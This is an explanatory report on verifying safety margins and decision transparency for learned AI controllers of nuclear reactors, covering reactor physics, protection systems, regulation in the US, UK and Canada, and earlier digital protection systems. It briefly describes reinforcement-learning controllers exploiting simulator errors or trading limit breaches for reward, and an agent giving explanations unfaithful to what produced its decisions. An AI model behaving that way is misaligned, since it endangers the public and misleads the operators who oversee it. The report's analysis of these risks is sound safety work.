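# Verifiable safety margins and transparent decisions for AI that controls nuclear reactors

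## How a reactor is controlled and what a safety margin is

A nuclear power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, and a control system holds that reaction at the power the plant needs. In working plants, the control system follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. Researchers are now building learned controllers, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated trials. One reason is that nuclear plants increasingly have to change their reactors' power to match grid demand (load-following), although designers meant most plants to run at constant output. Anyone who wants to install a learned controller will have to show people who did not build it how far the plant stays from its safety limits under the program's control, and why the program took each action.

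### Controlling the chain reaction

Most of the world's power reactors are pressurised water reactors. Water under high pressure flows through the core, slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and carries the heat to steam generators, which feed a turbine. Each fission of uranium-235 releases 2.43 neutrons on average, and the power depends on how many of them cause another fission. Engineers write k for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The power holds steady when k = 1 and grows when k is above 1. Because k differs only slightly from 1, engineers usually work with reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, and measure it in hundred-thousandths, or pcm.

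A person or a machine can control this process only because some neutrons arrive late. The figures here come from the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training text. More than 99% of neutrons are prompt, meaning they appear almost instantly, and they live for about a ten-thousandth of a second. The remaining 0.7% or so come from decaying fission products, about 13 seconds after the fission. If every neutron were prompt, a reactor at k = 1.001 would multiply its power by 2.7 every tenth of a second, or by about 22,000 every second. The late neutrons raise the average generation time to roughly a tenth of a second, so the same 2.7-fold increase takes well over a minute. Near k = 1.007, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, and no ordinary control can keep up.

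Operators adjust reactivity with two neutron absorbers, control rods and boron. Drive mechanisms push the rods into the core or pull them out. In automatic mode, according to the NRC's manual, the rod control system compares the average coolant temperature with a reference value that depends on turbine load. The sign of the difference determines which way the rods move, and its size determines how fast. Boron is dissolved in the coolant as boric acid. It acts evenly throughout the core but slowly, because pumps have to inject or dilute it. Large plants run with the rods almost fully withdrawn and use boron to offset the surplus reactivity of fresh fuel, diluting it month by month as the fuel burns.

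Much of a reactor's regulation needs no controller. Hotter fuel captures more neutrons without fission, and hotter water is less dense and slows neutrons less well, so in normal conditions a rise in either temperature lowers the power. The NRC gives the example of a cut in turbine load from 60% to 50%. The steam generators then remove less heat than the core produces, so the coolant warms. Suppose each extra degree Fahrenheit adds −20 pcm of reactivity, and each percentage point of lost power adds +10 pcm as the fuel cools. Each degree of warming then lowers power by two percentage points. After five degrees, the −100 pcm from the warmer water and the +100 pcm from the cooler fuel cancel, and power settles at 50%, matching the turbine, without any rod movement. Operators therefore change power mainly by changing the turbine load, and use rods and boron to bring the coolant temperature back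 to its programmed value.

These coefficients change over the life of the fuel. At boron concentrations above about 1,400 parts per million, the water's contribution becomes positive, because warming the coolant also expels boron from the core. The fuel's contribution stays negative and outweighs the water's, so the reactor remains stable. But after refuelling, a controller that learned from a half-used core would be running a reactor that responds somewhat differently.

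Xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, makes load-following difficult. Nearly all of it forms from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of 6.6 hours. Neutron capture destroys xenon, and so does its own decay, with a half-life of 9.1 hours. When power drops, the existing iodine at first keeps producing xenon at the old rate, but fewer neutrons are available to destroy it. The xenon builds up for hours and lowers reactivity. When power rises, xenon first dips, adding reactivity, then climbs to a higher level than before. Xenon takes about two days to reach a new balance, and after a full shutdown it peaks eight or nine hours later. It can also build up unevenly, shifting power towards the top or bottom of the core, an imbalance that engineers track as the axial offset. A good load-following controller therefore has to plan hours ahead, which is a large part of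 the appeal of optimisation and learning.

### Control, protection and defence in depth

The control system makes continuous small corrections to keep the reactor at its desired power, temperature and pressure in normal operation. A separate protection system uses different equipment and makes a yes-or-no decision. When a measured value crosses a set threshold, the system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling. This kind of shutdown is called a trip.

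The NRC's manual describes one reactor trip from sensor to core. Four independent channels measure the pressure in the pressuriser, the vessel that keeps the coolant from boiling. Each channel compares its reading with a threshold of 2,385 pounds per square inch, and the reactor trips when at least two readings exceed it. A single faulty instrument can therefore neither cause a trip nor prevent one. Two separate logic trains count the channels above the threshold, and each train has its own circuit breaker on the power supply to the rod drives. Opening either breaker cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the rods, and every rod falls into the core by gravity. Loss of electrical power, the most likely failure, therefore leaves the system in a safe state.

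The control system uses some measurements from the protection channels. These pass through isolation amplifiers, which are designed to prevent a short circuit or stray voltage on the control side from reaching the protection side, and the signals are never sent back. A learned controller on the control side would be isolated in the same way, so it could not hold the trip breakers closed, whatever it computed. It could still push the plant towards a trip or respond badly when a shared sensor fails. Because sensors are shared, if a protection instrument fails and upsets the plant, the protection system must still work after a second, independent failure.

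Engineers use several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to harm, a principle they call defence in depth. The core's own feedback and a careful control system make up the early layers. The later layers are the protection system, emergency cooling, a strong containment building and plans for people outside the fence. The layers need to be independent, and duplicating equipment does not guarantee this, since identical computers can share the same fault. Westinghouse's product brochure *Plant protection system* describes one remedy, a diverse actuation system that can trip the reactor using hardware and software different from those of the main protection system.

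### The ladder from normal operation to the safety limit

Between everyday operation and damage lies a ladder of values. One American pressurised water reactor gives typical figures for reactor power.

| Rung | What it is | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The range in which the control system holds the plant | Up to 100% of full power |
| Trip setpoint | The measured value at which the protection system acts | 109% |
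| Analytical limit | The value at which the accident analysis assumes the trip occurs | 112% |
| Safety limit | A value of a physical quantity that the plant must not exceed | Expressed in other quantities, such as fuel temperature |

When the instruments read 109%, the true steady power could be as high as 112% because of calibration and measurement errors, so the accident analysis assumes 112%. In a fast transient, power overshoots before the falling rods take effect, and the analysis has to calculate how that overshoot affects the hottest fuel rod.

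The plant's owner had earlier proposed raising this setpoint from 107% to 109% without changing the analytical limit. This would increase the control system's room above full power from seven points to nine and reduce the allowance for instrument error from five points to three. The physics of the core would stay the same. Because more room to operate leaves less allowance for error, someone has to justify the split. The NRC guide *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* covers how to choose setpoints and how to maintain the instruments so they keep working as assumed.

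Local overheating damages fuel, so safety limits are usually set on measures of it rather than on reactor power. One common measure is the temperature of the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tube around the fuel pellets. For a loss-of-coolant accident, American rules cap the calculated peak cladding temperature at 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), because hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases heat and makes the tube brittle. If an analysis puts the worst peak at 1,900 °F with uncertainty included, the margin is 300 °F.

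The other common measure is the distance from the boiling crisis. Small steam bubbles on the cladding normally help to carry heat away. If the heat flow gets too high, they merge into a film of vapour that insulates the metal, and the metal's temperature jumps. Engineers divide the heat flow that would trigger this crisis by the actual heat flow at the same spot, and call the result the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, or DNBR. A ratio of 1 would mean the crisis has begun, but the limit is set higher because the formula that predicts the crisis is fitted to scattered experimental data. The usual limit is 1.30 for the older W-3 formula and about 1.17 for the later WRB-1 formula, so a DNBR is hard to interpret without knowing which formula produced it. For example, a DNBR of 1.25 would fail under W-3 and pass under WRB-1.

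### A margin is a calculated claim

No instrument in an operating reactor reads DNBR, or the temperature of the hottest piece of cladding. The plant measures things it can reach, such as neutron levels, pressures, flow, and the coolant temperature on its way in and out of the reactor vessel, and a model connects these to the limit. For a quantity that must stay below a limit L, the safety margin is

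M = L − (Q + U),

where Q is the worst value the model predicts and U is the allowance for uncertainty. For DNBR, which must stay above its limit, the signs reverse. Only L is a fixed number on a page. Q and U both come out of calculations, and both can be wrong.

Q depends on the model and the conditions fed into it. EDF and AREVA's *Plant Characteristics taken into account in the Accident Analyses*, a chapter of the safety report for the British version of the EPR reactor, describes what goes into the accident analyses: the plant's geometry and initial conditions, the reactivity coefficients, the heat that remains after a trip, the instrument signals, the characteristics of the safety systems and the computer codes. A margin calculated for one set of these does not apply to another.

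The setpoint calculations for the AP1000, a Westinghouse design, illustrate the method for U. *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Trozzo, Williams and colleagues, 2006) lists more than a dozen sources of error in a single measuring channel, including sensor drift, calibration, temperature effects and the accuracy of the test equipment. Independent random errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 3% and 4% give a combined error of 5%. Westinghouse first adds together any errors that depend on one another, and adds known one-sided biases in full at the end. In the worked example for low pressuriser pressure, the trip setpoint is 1,825 pounds per square inch and the accident analysis assumes 1,800. The difference of 25 is 3.1% of the instrument's 800-pound span. If the combined error were 20 pounds, 5 would remain, and Westinghouse calls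 that remainder the margin. This margin applies only to the instrument setting and is smaller than the safety margin defined above.

Such a figure rests on several assumptions. Trozzo and colleagues write that the total error is "believed" to be a 95/95 value, meaning 95% probability at 95% confidence. Their formula assumes that the plant regularly reviews its calibration and drift records, and they note that the allowance would have to be larger without these reviews. Because the detailed design was unfinished, they used typical industry values and left a final reconciliation until before the first fuel loading. The NRC approved the full version of the report in 2007. The public version leaves the individual error values blank for commercial reasons, so a member of the public can check the method but cannot redo the calculation.

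The safety margin calculation also depends on the control system. Accident analyses assume that the plant was inside its normal band when the accident began, and the control system keeps it there. For that reason, Tuley (2012), in *Westinghouse Generic Setpoint Methodology*, calculates uncertainties for control functions as well as for trips, and includes the controller's accuracy among the error terms. A learned controller would need a defensible number for that term. If it let the axial offset drift outside the assumed band during load-following, the published margin would no longer apply, even if the plant never came near a trip setpoint.

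### Three kinds of learned controller

Imitation is the most conservative way to build an AI controller. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained neural networks to copy an expert controller for load-following in a pressurised water reactor. The expert is an optimiser. At every step it uses a model of the core and the coming power demand to search for the sequence of boron injections and dilutions that keeps the axial offset close to its target without breaching a hard limit on the deviation. This search is slow, while a trained network produces a decision almost at once. The team first trained the networks on about 80,000 of the expert's decisions, recorded from 260 simulated 48-hour runs, and then added another 100 runs to the training set. However, a network trained this way learns the expert's actions but not the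 reasons for them, so a small error can carry the plant into a state that the training data barely covered, where the next error may be larger.

Reinforcement learning does not rely on an expert. The program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to increase the expected total reward. For a reactor, the reward might add points for following demand closely and subtract points for approaching a limit. The attraction is that the program can discover strategies no engineer wrote down, but it can also exploit errors in the simulator. Because a penalty discourages crossing a limit without forbidding it, the program can also learn a strategy with a small chance of crossing one if the reward for following demand is large enough, unless the designer enforces the limit by some other means.

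A language model trained on text can work as an agent that reads plant data and procedures, sends a request to a tool such as a simulation code, receives the result, and decides on the next step. With the right connections, one of those tools could change a setpoint. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2025, counts large language models among the newer capabilities the industry is exploring. Such an agent can handle instructions and unusual combinations of events that a numerical controller has no input for. It can also explain its decisions fluently, but an explanation may have little to do with what produced the decision. Its possible behaviours are also harder to enumerate than a numerical controller's, because almost any text can be an input.

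Any of these programs could fill several roles in a plant. As an adviser, it recommends an action and an operator decides. The classic applications that the IAEA lists, such as condition monitoring, fault diagnosis and maintenance planning, are all advisory. One step closer to direct control, the program supplies a proposal to conventional software. Beja-Battais and colleagues also tested their networks this way, using the network's answer as the starting guess for the expert optimiser, which made the final choice. A program could also set targets, such as a schedule of power levels, for an ordinary control system to carry out. In direct control, it sends commands to the rods or the boron system itself, perhaps through a safety filter, a simpler program that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks it if it could breach a limit. Putting learned software into the protection system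 would differ from all these uses, because the case for tolerating mistakes elsewhere depends on that system.

Whether a program advises an operator or controls the reactor directly matters at least as much as what type of program it is. A mediocre program that only gives advice wastes the operator's time, though an operator who stops checking the advice has in effect handed over control. Using the same program for direct control requires evidence about every command it might send.

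### The two requirements

A safety margin is verifiable when whoever claims it states the physical quantity, its limit, the conditions under which the claim holds and the confidence attached to it, and supplies a check that an outsider can repeat. "The controller keeps the reactor safe" meets none of these requirements. A claim that could meet them would be roughly that DNBR stays above 1.17 by the WRB-1 formula, during any change between 50% and 100% power at up to 2% per minute, from any xenon state the plant can reach in the first year of a fuel cycle, with 95% probability at 95% confidence, and it would come with the model, the controller and the test cases. An outsider may still reject this claim, perhaps because the model is poor, but the disagreement is then about something specific. A claim that only its author can check remains unverified, however careful the author was. The outsider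 is usually a regulator or an independent assessor with access to confidential data, as the AP1000 figures show.

Regulators already expect something close to this of the plant as a whole. In slides for research-reactor operators, Norbert Carte, who reviews instrumentation and control systems at the NRC, quotes the American rule that applicants must include a "determination of the margins of safety" for normal operation and for the transients they anticipate over the plant's life. Carte (2024), in *NRC R&D Grants*, also sets out an order for the argument: establish the goals, describe how the design meets them, explain why that approach is adequate, and provide the evidence. Developers of learned controllers tend to bring the evidence, in a table of test results, but most of the difficulty is in explaining why the approach is adequate.

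A decision is transparent when an outsider can trace it to the measurements and software version that produced it, the people who must act on it can understand it, its explanation is faithful, and a named person is responsible for it. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the decision, not just a plausible one. Suppose a controller dilutes the boron at three in the morning, after a drop in power, and reports that xenon was building up. Xenon probably was building up, but if the controller was actually responding to a drifting temperature sensor, the report gives the wrong reason for the decision, and an operator who trusts it will not check the sensor.

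A controller can have a verifiable safety margin without making transparent decisions, and vice versa. A ten-line rule for boron may be easy to read even though nobody has worked out how it affects the axial offset after many hours at half power. A neural network behind a well-tested safety filter may have a sound margin, but its operators may be unable to explain why its output was 40 litres of boric acid rather than 60.

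## What nuclear rules ask of a controller, and how they apply to AI

US reactor rules were not written with learned controllers in mind. Most of them specify what a plant must achieve and leave the technology to the designer, so a developer can find out fairly precisely what a controller has to guarantee. It is much harder to find out what would count as evidence of that guarantee when the controller is a neural network. Britain regulates differently but has run into much the same problem.

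### The American design criteria

The basic American requirements are the general design criteria attached to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations. They are minimum requirements for water-cooled power reactors and guidance for other types. CustomsMobile's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* reproduces the text in force in August 2026. About ten of the criteria are relevant to a program that moves rods or boron.

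Criterion 10 comes closest to a rule about safety margins. The core and its cooling, control and protection systems must have "appropriate margin" to keep the fuel within its design limits, both in normal operation and during events that a plant should expect at least once in its life, such as a turbine trip or the loss of outside power. Because the criterion covers the control system, a controller that reduces the margin is a licensing matter even if the protection system would always intervene. The criterion gives no figure for "appropriate", so one must be set in the plant's own analysis. Under Criterion 13, controls must keep the important variables within prescribed ranges. Under Criterion 12, power oscillations that could breach the fuel limits must be either impossible or easy to detect and suppress. Xenon can cause such oscillations between the top and bottom of a core, and a controller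 that corrected the axial offset at the wrong moment could make them bigger.

Criteria 20 to 23 cover the protection system, which must act automatically, survive any single failure, use diverse designs where practical, and fail into a safe state. Criterion 24 requires it to be separate enough from the control system that if any single control component fails, the remaining protection system still meets all its requirements.

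Criterion 25 probably matters most for a learned program on the control side. It requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after "any single malfunction of the reactivity control systems", such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. Engineers typically meet this requirement by assuming the worst the hardware can do, for instance rods coming out at top speed. If that analysis holds, it applies whether a broken relay or a badly trained network caused the malfunction. A developer can therefore reuse a good deal of existing safety analysis without proving anything about the network.

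This has limits. Rods and boron normally have separate controls, so ordinary malfunctions affect one or the other. A learned controller that commands both could withdraw rods while diluting the boron, and the plant's analysis may not cover that combination. Criterion 26 requires two independent reactivity control systems of different design, so a developer who put one program in charge of both would have to argue that they were still independent. The introduction to the criteria also lists matters the regulator has yet to settle, including "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements", which could occur in two computers running the same trained network.

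The criteria require little transparency. Under Criterion 1, the plant's owner must keep records of the design and testing of important equipment for the life of the plant, but no criterion requires a record of why a controller took a particular action. Such a record is less necessary for a conventional controller, because an engineer can usually work out the reason afterwards from the measurements and the written rule.

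### Limits, setpoints and changes to the plant

Every American power reactor licence includes technical specifications, which turn the safety analysis into conditions that the operators must obey. Section 50.36 of the regulations lists what the specifications must contain. Safety limits protect physical barriers such as the fuel cladding, and if the reactor exceeds one, the operators must shut it down. The specifications also contain the trip setpoints. Limiting conditions for operation cover any variable that is a starting condition in the accident analysis, such as the axial offset. If the plant doesn't meet one of these conditions, the operators must carry out a specified remedy or shut down the reactor.

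These documents are a reasonable place for a developer to start because they contain legally binding numbers. A learned controller that follows demand and stays inside every limiting condition keeps the plant within the starting conditions of its accident analysis. An inspector can check this from plant data without understanding the network, but only for what the controller has done so far.

Installing a learned controller in an existing plant would also fall under section 50.59, which determines when a licensee needs the NRC's approval before changing the plant. One of its tests is whether the change could make important equipment malfunction with a result that the plant's safety analysis has not considered. To answer that, the licensee has to list the ways the network could go wrong, which is hard to do with any confidence. Retraining the network would be another change and would raise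 the same question.

### Who may change a reactor's power

Under Part 50, a plant's owner may let only licensed operators manipulate the controls, defined as any apparatus whose manipulation directly affects reactivity or power. Adjusting other equipment that may alter the power requires the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator who is present at the controls. Automatic rod control has coexisted with these rules for decades, with an operator who switches it on, watches it and can take over. A learned controller used in the same way would not obviously break the rules, but a grid company's computer would break them if it changed the reactor's power without an operator's consent.

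Part 53, which took effect in April 2026, is more accommodating. It is an optional, performance-based framework that applicants can use for any type of commercial reactor. The July 2026 text in eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* permits load-following if the plant has an immediate way to refuse demands that could challenge safe operation or that the state of the equipment rules out. Any one of the following is enough:

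- an automatic protection system with more cautious setpoints than those credited for protecting the reactor
- an automated control system
- a licensed operator

Part 53 normally requires a licensed operator to monitor the plant whenever someone adjusts equipment, other than the controls, that may affect the reactor's power. This requirement does not apply during load-following.

The paragraph clearly permits automated load-following, but it does not require the automated system that refuses demands to be separate from the one that follows them. Read literally, it would allow one learned controller to do both jobs, and a flaw in its training could then affect both. A developer who wanted a case that outsiders could check would do better to rely on the cautious setpoints, because these are fixed numbers that anyone can compare with the safety analysis.

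Other clauses keep people in charge. With narrow exceptions, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is immediately necessary to protect the public, but a suitably licensed person must approve the action first. So a learned controller could not decide on its own that an emergency justified breaking those conditions.

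The rules are less clear on remote operation. Under the older rules, the consenting operator must be at the controls, and Criterion 19 requires a control room from which people can run the plant and keep it safe after an accident. The Part 53 clause on adjusting equipment specifies who must be monitoring the plant but not from where, so it does not itself rule out remote monitoring. However, the owner must also maintain the staffing set out in an approved plan, and a proposed remote control room would have to be consistent with that plan.

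Remote operation matters most for microreactors, since a full crew at every small site would be expensive. The NRC has proposed a separate Part 57 for them, titled "Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles" in a list of planned rules from the HPS (2026), the American professional society for radiation protection. The proposal would affect 20 other parts of the regulations, including Part 50 but not Part 55, which governs operators' licences. Any special rules for microreactor operators would therefore presumably be in Part 57 itself. Part 57 was still a proposal in late October 2026, so a developer cannot yet rely on it.

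### The British approach

British law sets nuclear licensees the goal of making risk as low as reasonably practicable. In practice, a licensee must adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The licensee must argue in a safety case that the plant meets this goal, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the argument with the help of its published *Safety Assessment Principles*.

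Under this approach, the developer of a learned controller can expect to be asked why the plant needs one. The answer has to be about safety, so following demand more cheaply, which is a commercial benefit, would not be enough. If a conventional optimiser could do the job with fewer unknown ways of failing, the licensee would have to explain why it chose something else. The networks that Beja-Battais and colleagues trained are copies of such an optimiser, and their main advantage is speed. That speed might be a good answer if, for example, it lets the controller hold the axial offset closer to its target.

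Where safety depends on software, the ONR requires both "production excellence" and "independent confidence-building measures". Production excellence means that the developer followed accepted standards and quality procedures from specification to commissioning, and tested every function. Independent confidence-building measures are checks of the finished product and its test programme by people independent of the supplier. The ONR requires both because a careful process can still produce a faulty program, and a check at the end can miss faults that a careful process would have prevented. If the evidence of production excellence has weaknesses, the licensee can add measures to compensate for them.

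A neural network fits neither demand well. Production excellence depends on an accepted standard for building the system, and the nuclear industry has no established standard for training networks. Independent checkers usually analyse a program's code, but a trained network's code is mostly repetitive arithmetic, and the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that no engineer chose. The checkers would have to examine the training data, run their own tests, or try to prove properties of the network mathematically. The ONR scales its demands to the importance of the system, so developers have a strong reason to keep learned software out of the protection system.

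### The three-regulator paper

In September 2024 the ONR, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) set out their shared view of AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper's main tool is a grid that classifies AI systems by how much they do without people and how serious a failure would be. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators would not bind the others.

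| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI acts, with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Developers may have more flexibility | People have less time to catch errors, so upkeep of the model matters more |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | People can check the output first, but need a robust way to do so. Example: help with designing safety systems | The AI must work properly, or sturdier systems must contain its failures. Example: AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

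The regulators thus give control algorithms as an example of the most demanding category. The developer of a load-following controller might argue for the upper row because the protection system would catch any mistake. The regulators warn against doing this too quickly, using the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the protection system has to act more often than it should, even though nobody would have called the maintenance program a safety system. A load-following controller that regularly pushed the plant close to its trip setpoints would have a similar effect.

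The regulators write that it is not currently feasible to interpret transparently how an AI system's output relates to its inputs. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and notice when one malfunctions, but with a black box they may distrust every output, or trust it so completely that they stop checking. The regulators suggest building the system from small modules with defined functions, so that engineers can trace a fault to one of them. They also suggest displays of uncertainty and alarms for questionable performance. These measures would help an operator decide when to doubt the controller, but would not explain why it took a particular action. The regulators do not ask for a faithful explanation of each action.

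CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC say that nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They also think that testing alone cannot provide significant assurance for most AI systems, because there are too many internal states to test. They prefer to have conventional equipment limit what the AI can do. If every output that the equipment lets through is safe, the safety claim can rest on that equipment. This condition is hard to meet in a reactor, because the same injection of boric acid can be harmless or unhelpful depending on the xenon in the core and the power over the previous day, so a fixed cap on the size of each action would not be enough.

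Existing standards offer only partial help. The regulators list several from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), including IEC 61513 for nuclear instrumentation and control systems as a whole, IEC 60880 for software in the most important safety functions, and IEC 62138 for software in less important ones. All were written for conventional software. General standards for managing an AI system over its life are not specific to nuclear plants. The regulators concluded that standards for nuclear AI did not yet provide enough assurance where failure would have serious consequences, and that new consensus standards were unlikely soon. In the meantime, they advise developers to start from the existing nuclear standards, identify where AI does not fit them, and deal with the remaining risk by other means.

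### The search for gaps in the American rules

In June 2023, the NRC began a systematic check of its own rules, carried out by a contractor, the Southwest Research Institute. According to the NRC, the October 2024 report covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe methods NRC staff accept for meeting the regulations. The reviewers asked whether anyone could use AI within a guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether it gave enough help in evaluating the result. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, or at most about one in seven. The trade journal NEI Magazine describes the eight categories of gaps.

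| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person performs a task that AI could perform |
| Special computations | Guidance is generally insufficient for evaluating calculations that use AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | AI may need extra tests, including tests of malfunctions and fail-safe behaviour |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | The guide protects people in a control room that might no longer need them |
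| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people do this work; this category contains the most guides |
| Software for safety-related uses | The guidance is adequate for AI but may need additions |
| Radiation safety support | The guide reserves some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear what operators should practise, and whether AI needs a handover switch |

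The reviewers thought an AI controller could conflict mainly with regulations that assume a human will act, but most regulations require an action without specifying who or what performs it. Most also leave the method of calculation open, but models of emergency core cooling and fracture toughness must be based on physics. A purely learned model would therefore be hard to use for calculating the peak cladding temperature in a loss-of-coolant analysis. The reviewers found no similar requirement that a controller be based on physics.

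The number 71 is a poor measure of how hard the gaps are to fill. Rewording a guide that assumes a technician will read a gauge is easy, but deciding how an applicant should demonstrate the reliability of a learned controller is a research problem that could hold up a project by itself. The contractor seems to have recognised this, because it recommended new general guides on the difficult subjects that affect many documents, including data quality, tests that cover rare events, and fail-safe designs that can detect inputs unlike the training data.

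An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. Dennis (2025) presented its conclusions in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* at a public workshop that September. The five preferred options were, in the order listed, a technical report in the agency's NUREG series, a research information letter, interim staff guidance, a desk guide for staff, and a universal regulatory guide on AI. The four less desirable options were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on consensus AI standards, leaving everything as it was, and, last on the list, writing new regulations.

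The working group was more cautious than the contractor. It kept a universal guide among the preferred options, but recommended that each technical area choose its own kind of document and begin with near-term uses, such as online monitoring. This makes sense for an agency that mostly sees advisory tools, but guidance on reactor control will probably come later. The first documents may also be reports and letters, which carry less weight with an applicant than a method the staff have formally accepted. Dennis acknowledged that, until guidance exists, both the applicant and the evaluator find it difficult to tell whether an application is complete.

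Little formal guidance seems to have followed. At a symposium in March 2026, NRC staff and national laboratories discussed a draft report on a trial review of an AI system, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The next workshop took place on 15 September 2026. Under a presidential order, the NRC now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. In early November, its *Super Intelligence* page listed the September workshop, a steering committee and a September 2025 strategic plan among the agency's accomplishments, but no guide for evaluating AI in a plant.

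### Whether the existing rules are enough

The NRC's position has been consistent. In February 2025, Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* quoted Dennis as saying that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI. In November 2026, the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient", though it allowed that some areas might need clarification. Industry representatives mostly want to keep that flexibility. Lamb's memo, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, records that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called for a flexible framework, and that companies asked for regulatory sandboxes in which to work through safety-related uses with the NRC.

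The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, is among those who disagree. It objects to loosening nuclear safety review and to government plans for reactors that operate with less human intervention.

Part of the disagreement is about what "sufficient" means. If it means that the rules allow AI, the gap study supports the NRC, since few of them would forbid it. But a rule can permit a learned controller without giving a reviewer any way to tell a safe one from an unsafe one. The NRC's own documents support the critics on this second point, since the agency co-signed the statement that nobody can quantify an AI component's failure probability, and its working group put leaving the guidance unchanged near the bottom of its list.

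The rules are changing. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to overhaul its regulations and license reactors faster. When the NRC announced a proposed rewrite of the reactor rules in July 2026, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". According to Power Magazine, the package would update the controls on changes to a plant's licensing basis and make more use of risk-informed methods, while keeping "reasonable assurance" as the standard for safety findings. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), published in September, describes a proposed overhaul that would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants.

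Two smaller changes are further along. In October the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences use analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations run by the Energy Department or the Department of War. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, called it the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order. The rule could help in licensing a learned controller that had run on a government demonstration reactor, although the NRC says it will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. In November the agency announced a direct final rule on its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to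 Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). A learned controller on an otherwise familiar reactor might not qualify, though it would be strange for the committee not to review the first one.

None of this is a decision to let AI run reactors, and some old requirements may be more conservative than necessary. The critics' concern is most persuasive when the two developments combine, because an allowance that looks unnecessary for a plant with a well-understood controller may be needed to cover the errors of a poorly understood one. If the NRC reduces such an allowance based on past operation, its evidence will come from conventional controllers, and a licensee who later installs a learned controller would have to show that the reduction is still justified.

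## How regulators licensed earlier computer-based safety systems

Regulators have been deciding whether to trust computers with reactor safety since the 1970s, and their decisions show what satisfies them better than the general wording of the rules does. Three of the cases below are protection systems whose programs engineers wrote line by line. The fourth is a set of statistical models that learn from plant data and check the plant's instruments, and it is the closest precedent for a learned controller.

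### The core protection calculators

Arkansas Nuclear One, Unit 2 was the first American plant to use digital computers in the logic that trips the reactor, according to NRC's *Digital Computer Protection System*. The computers handled two trips, one based on the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) and one on local power density (the heat produced in a short length of fuel). Dedicated minicomputers called core protection calculators calculated both while the plant ran. NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* describes four channels, each in its own cabinet, that signaled a trip if the calculated values went beyond the fuel's design limits.

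The NRC's criteria for analogue equipment did not suit a computer program, so the reviewers had to decide what to ask for as they went. They examined the algorithms and their uncertainties as well as the hardware and software. By September 1978 the evidence included a qualification test of a single channel and a written procedure for changing the software. In review papers, the NRC also called for a better checklist for making program discs, so that someone would verify what had been loaded.

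The staff required the applicant to disconnect the data links from the calculators to the main plant computer after each startup. William Kerr, a member of the agency's advisory committee, objected that the extra information could make both protection and control more reliable, and called the staff's arguments "unconvincing". Kerr's point about the information was reasonable, but it is harder to prove that data flows only one way than to promise it, and disconnecting the links made that proof unnecessary.

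The review continued after the first licence was issued. In June 1981, before the reactor's second fuel cycle, NRC staff reported that they had run out of time to finish four parts of it, including the formula for predicting the boiling crisis and the method for combining uncertainties statistically. In August 1982 the designer, Combustion Engineering, told the plant's owner and the NRC about a software discrepancy that affected several plants of the same design, a kind of fault that duplicate channels do not protect against.

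The plant could quantify the accuracy of the calculation. According to its technical specifications, the trip calculations include uncertainties in the measurements, the calculation and the processor, plus allowances for changing conditions. Those figures are valid only if the program does what its designers intended, so they can't replace a probability of failure on demand. The NRC later accepted a separate, diverse system for shutting down the reactor under a rule about events in which the normal trip fails.

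### Darlington

Ontario's Darlington station was the first in Canada to leave the decision to trip a reactor entirely to software. It had two independent shutdown systems, designed differently so they would be less likely to share an error. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* puts the combined size of their software at 7,000 lines of Fortran and 13,000 lines of Pascal. Most of the calculations were simple, such as checking whether a weighted signal lay between two limits, and the output was a single yes or no.

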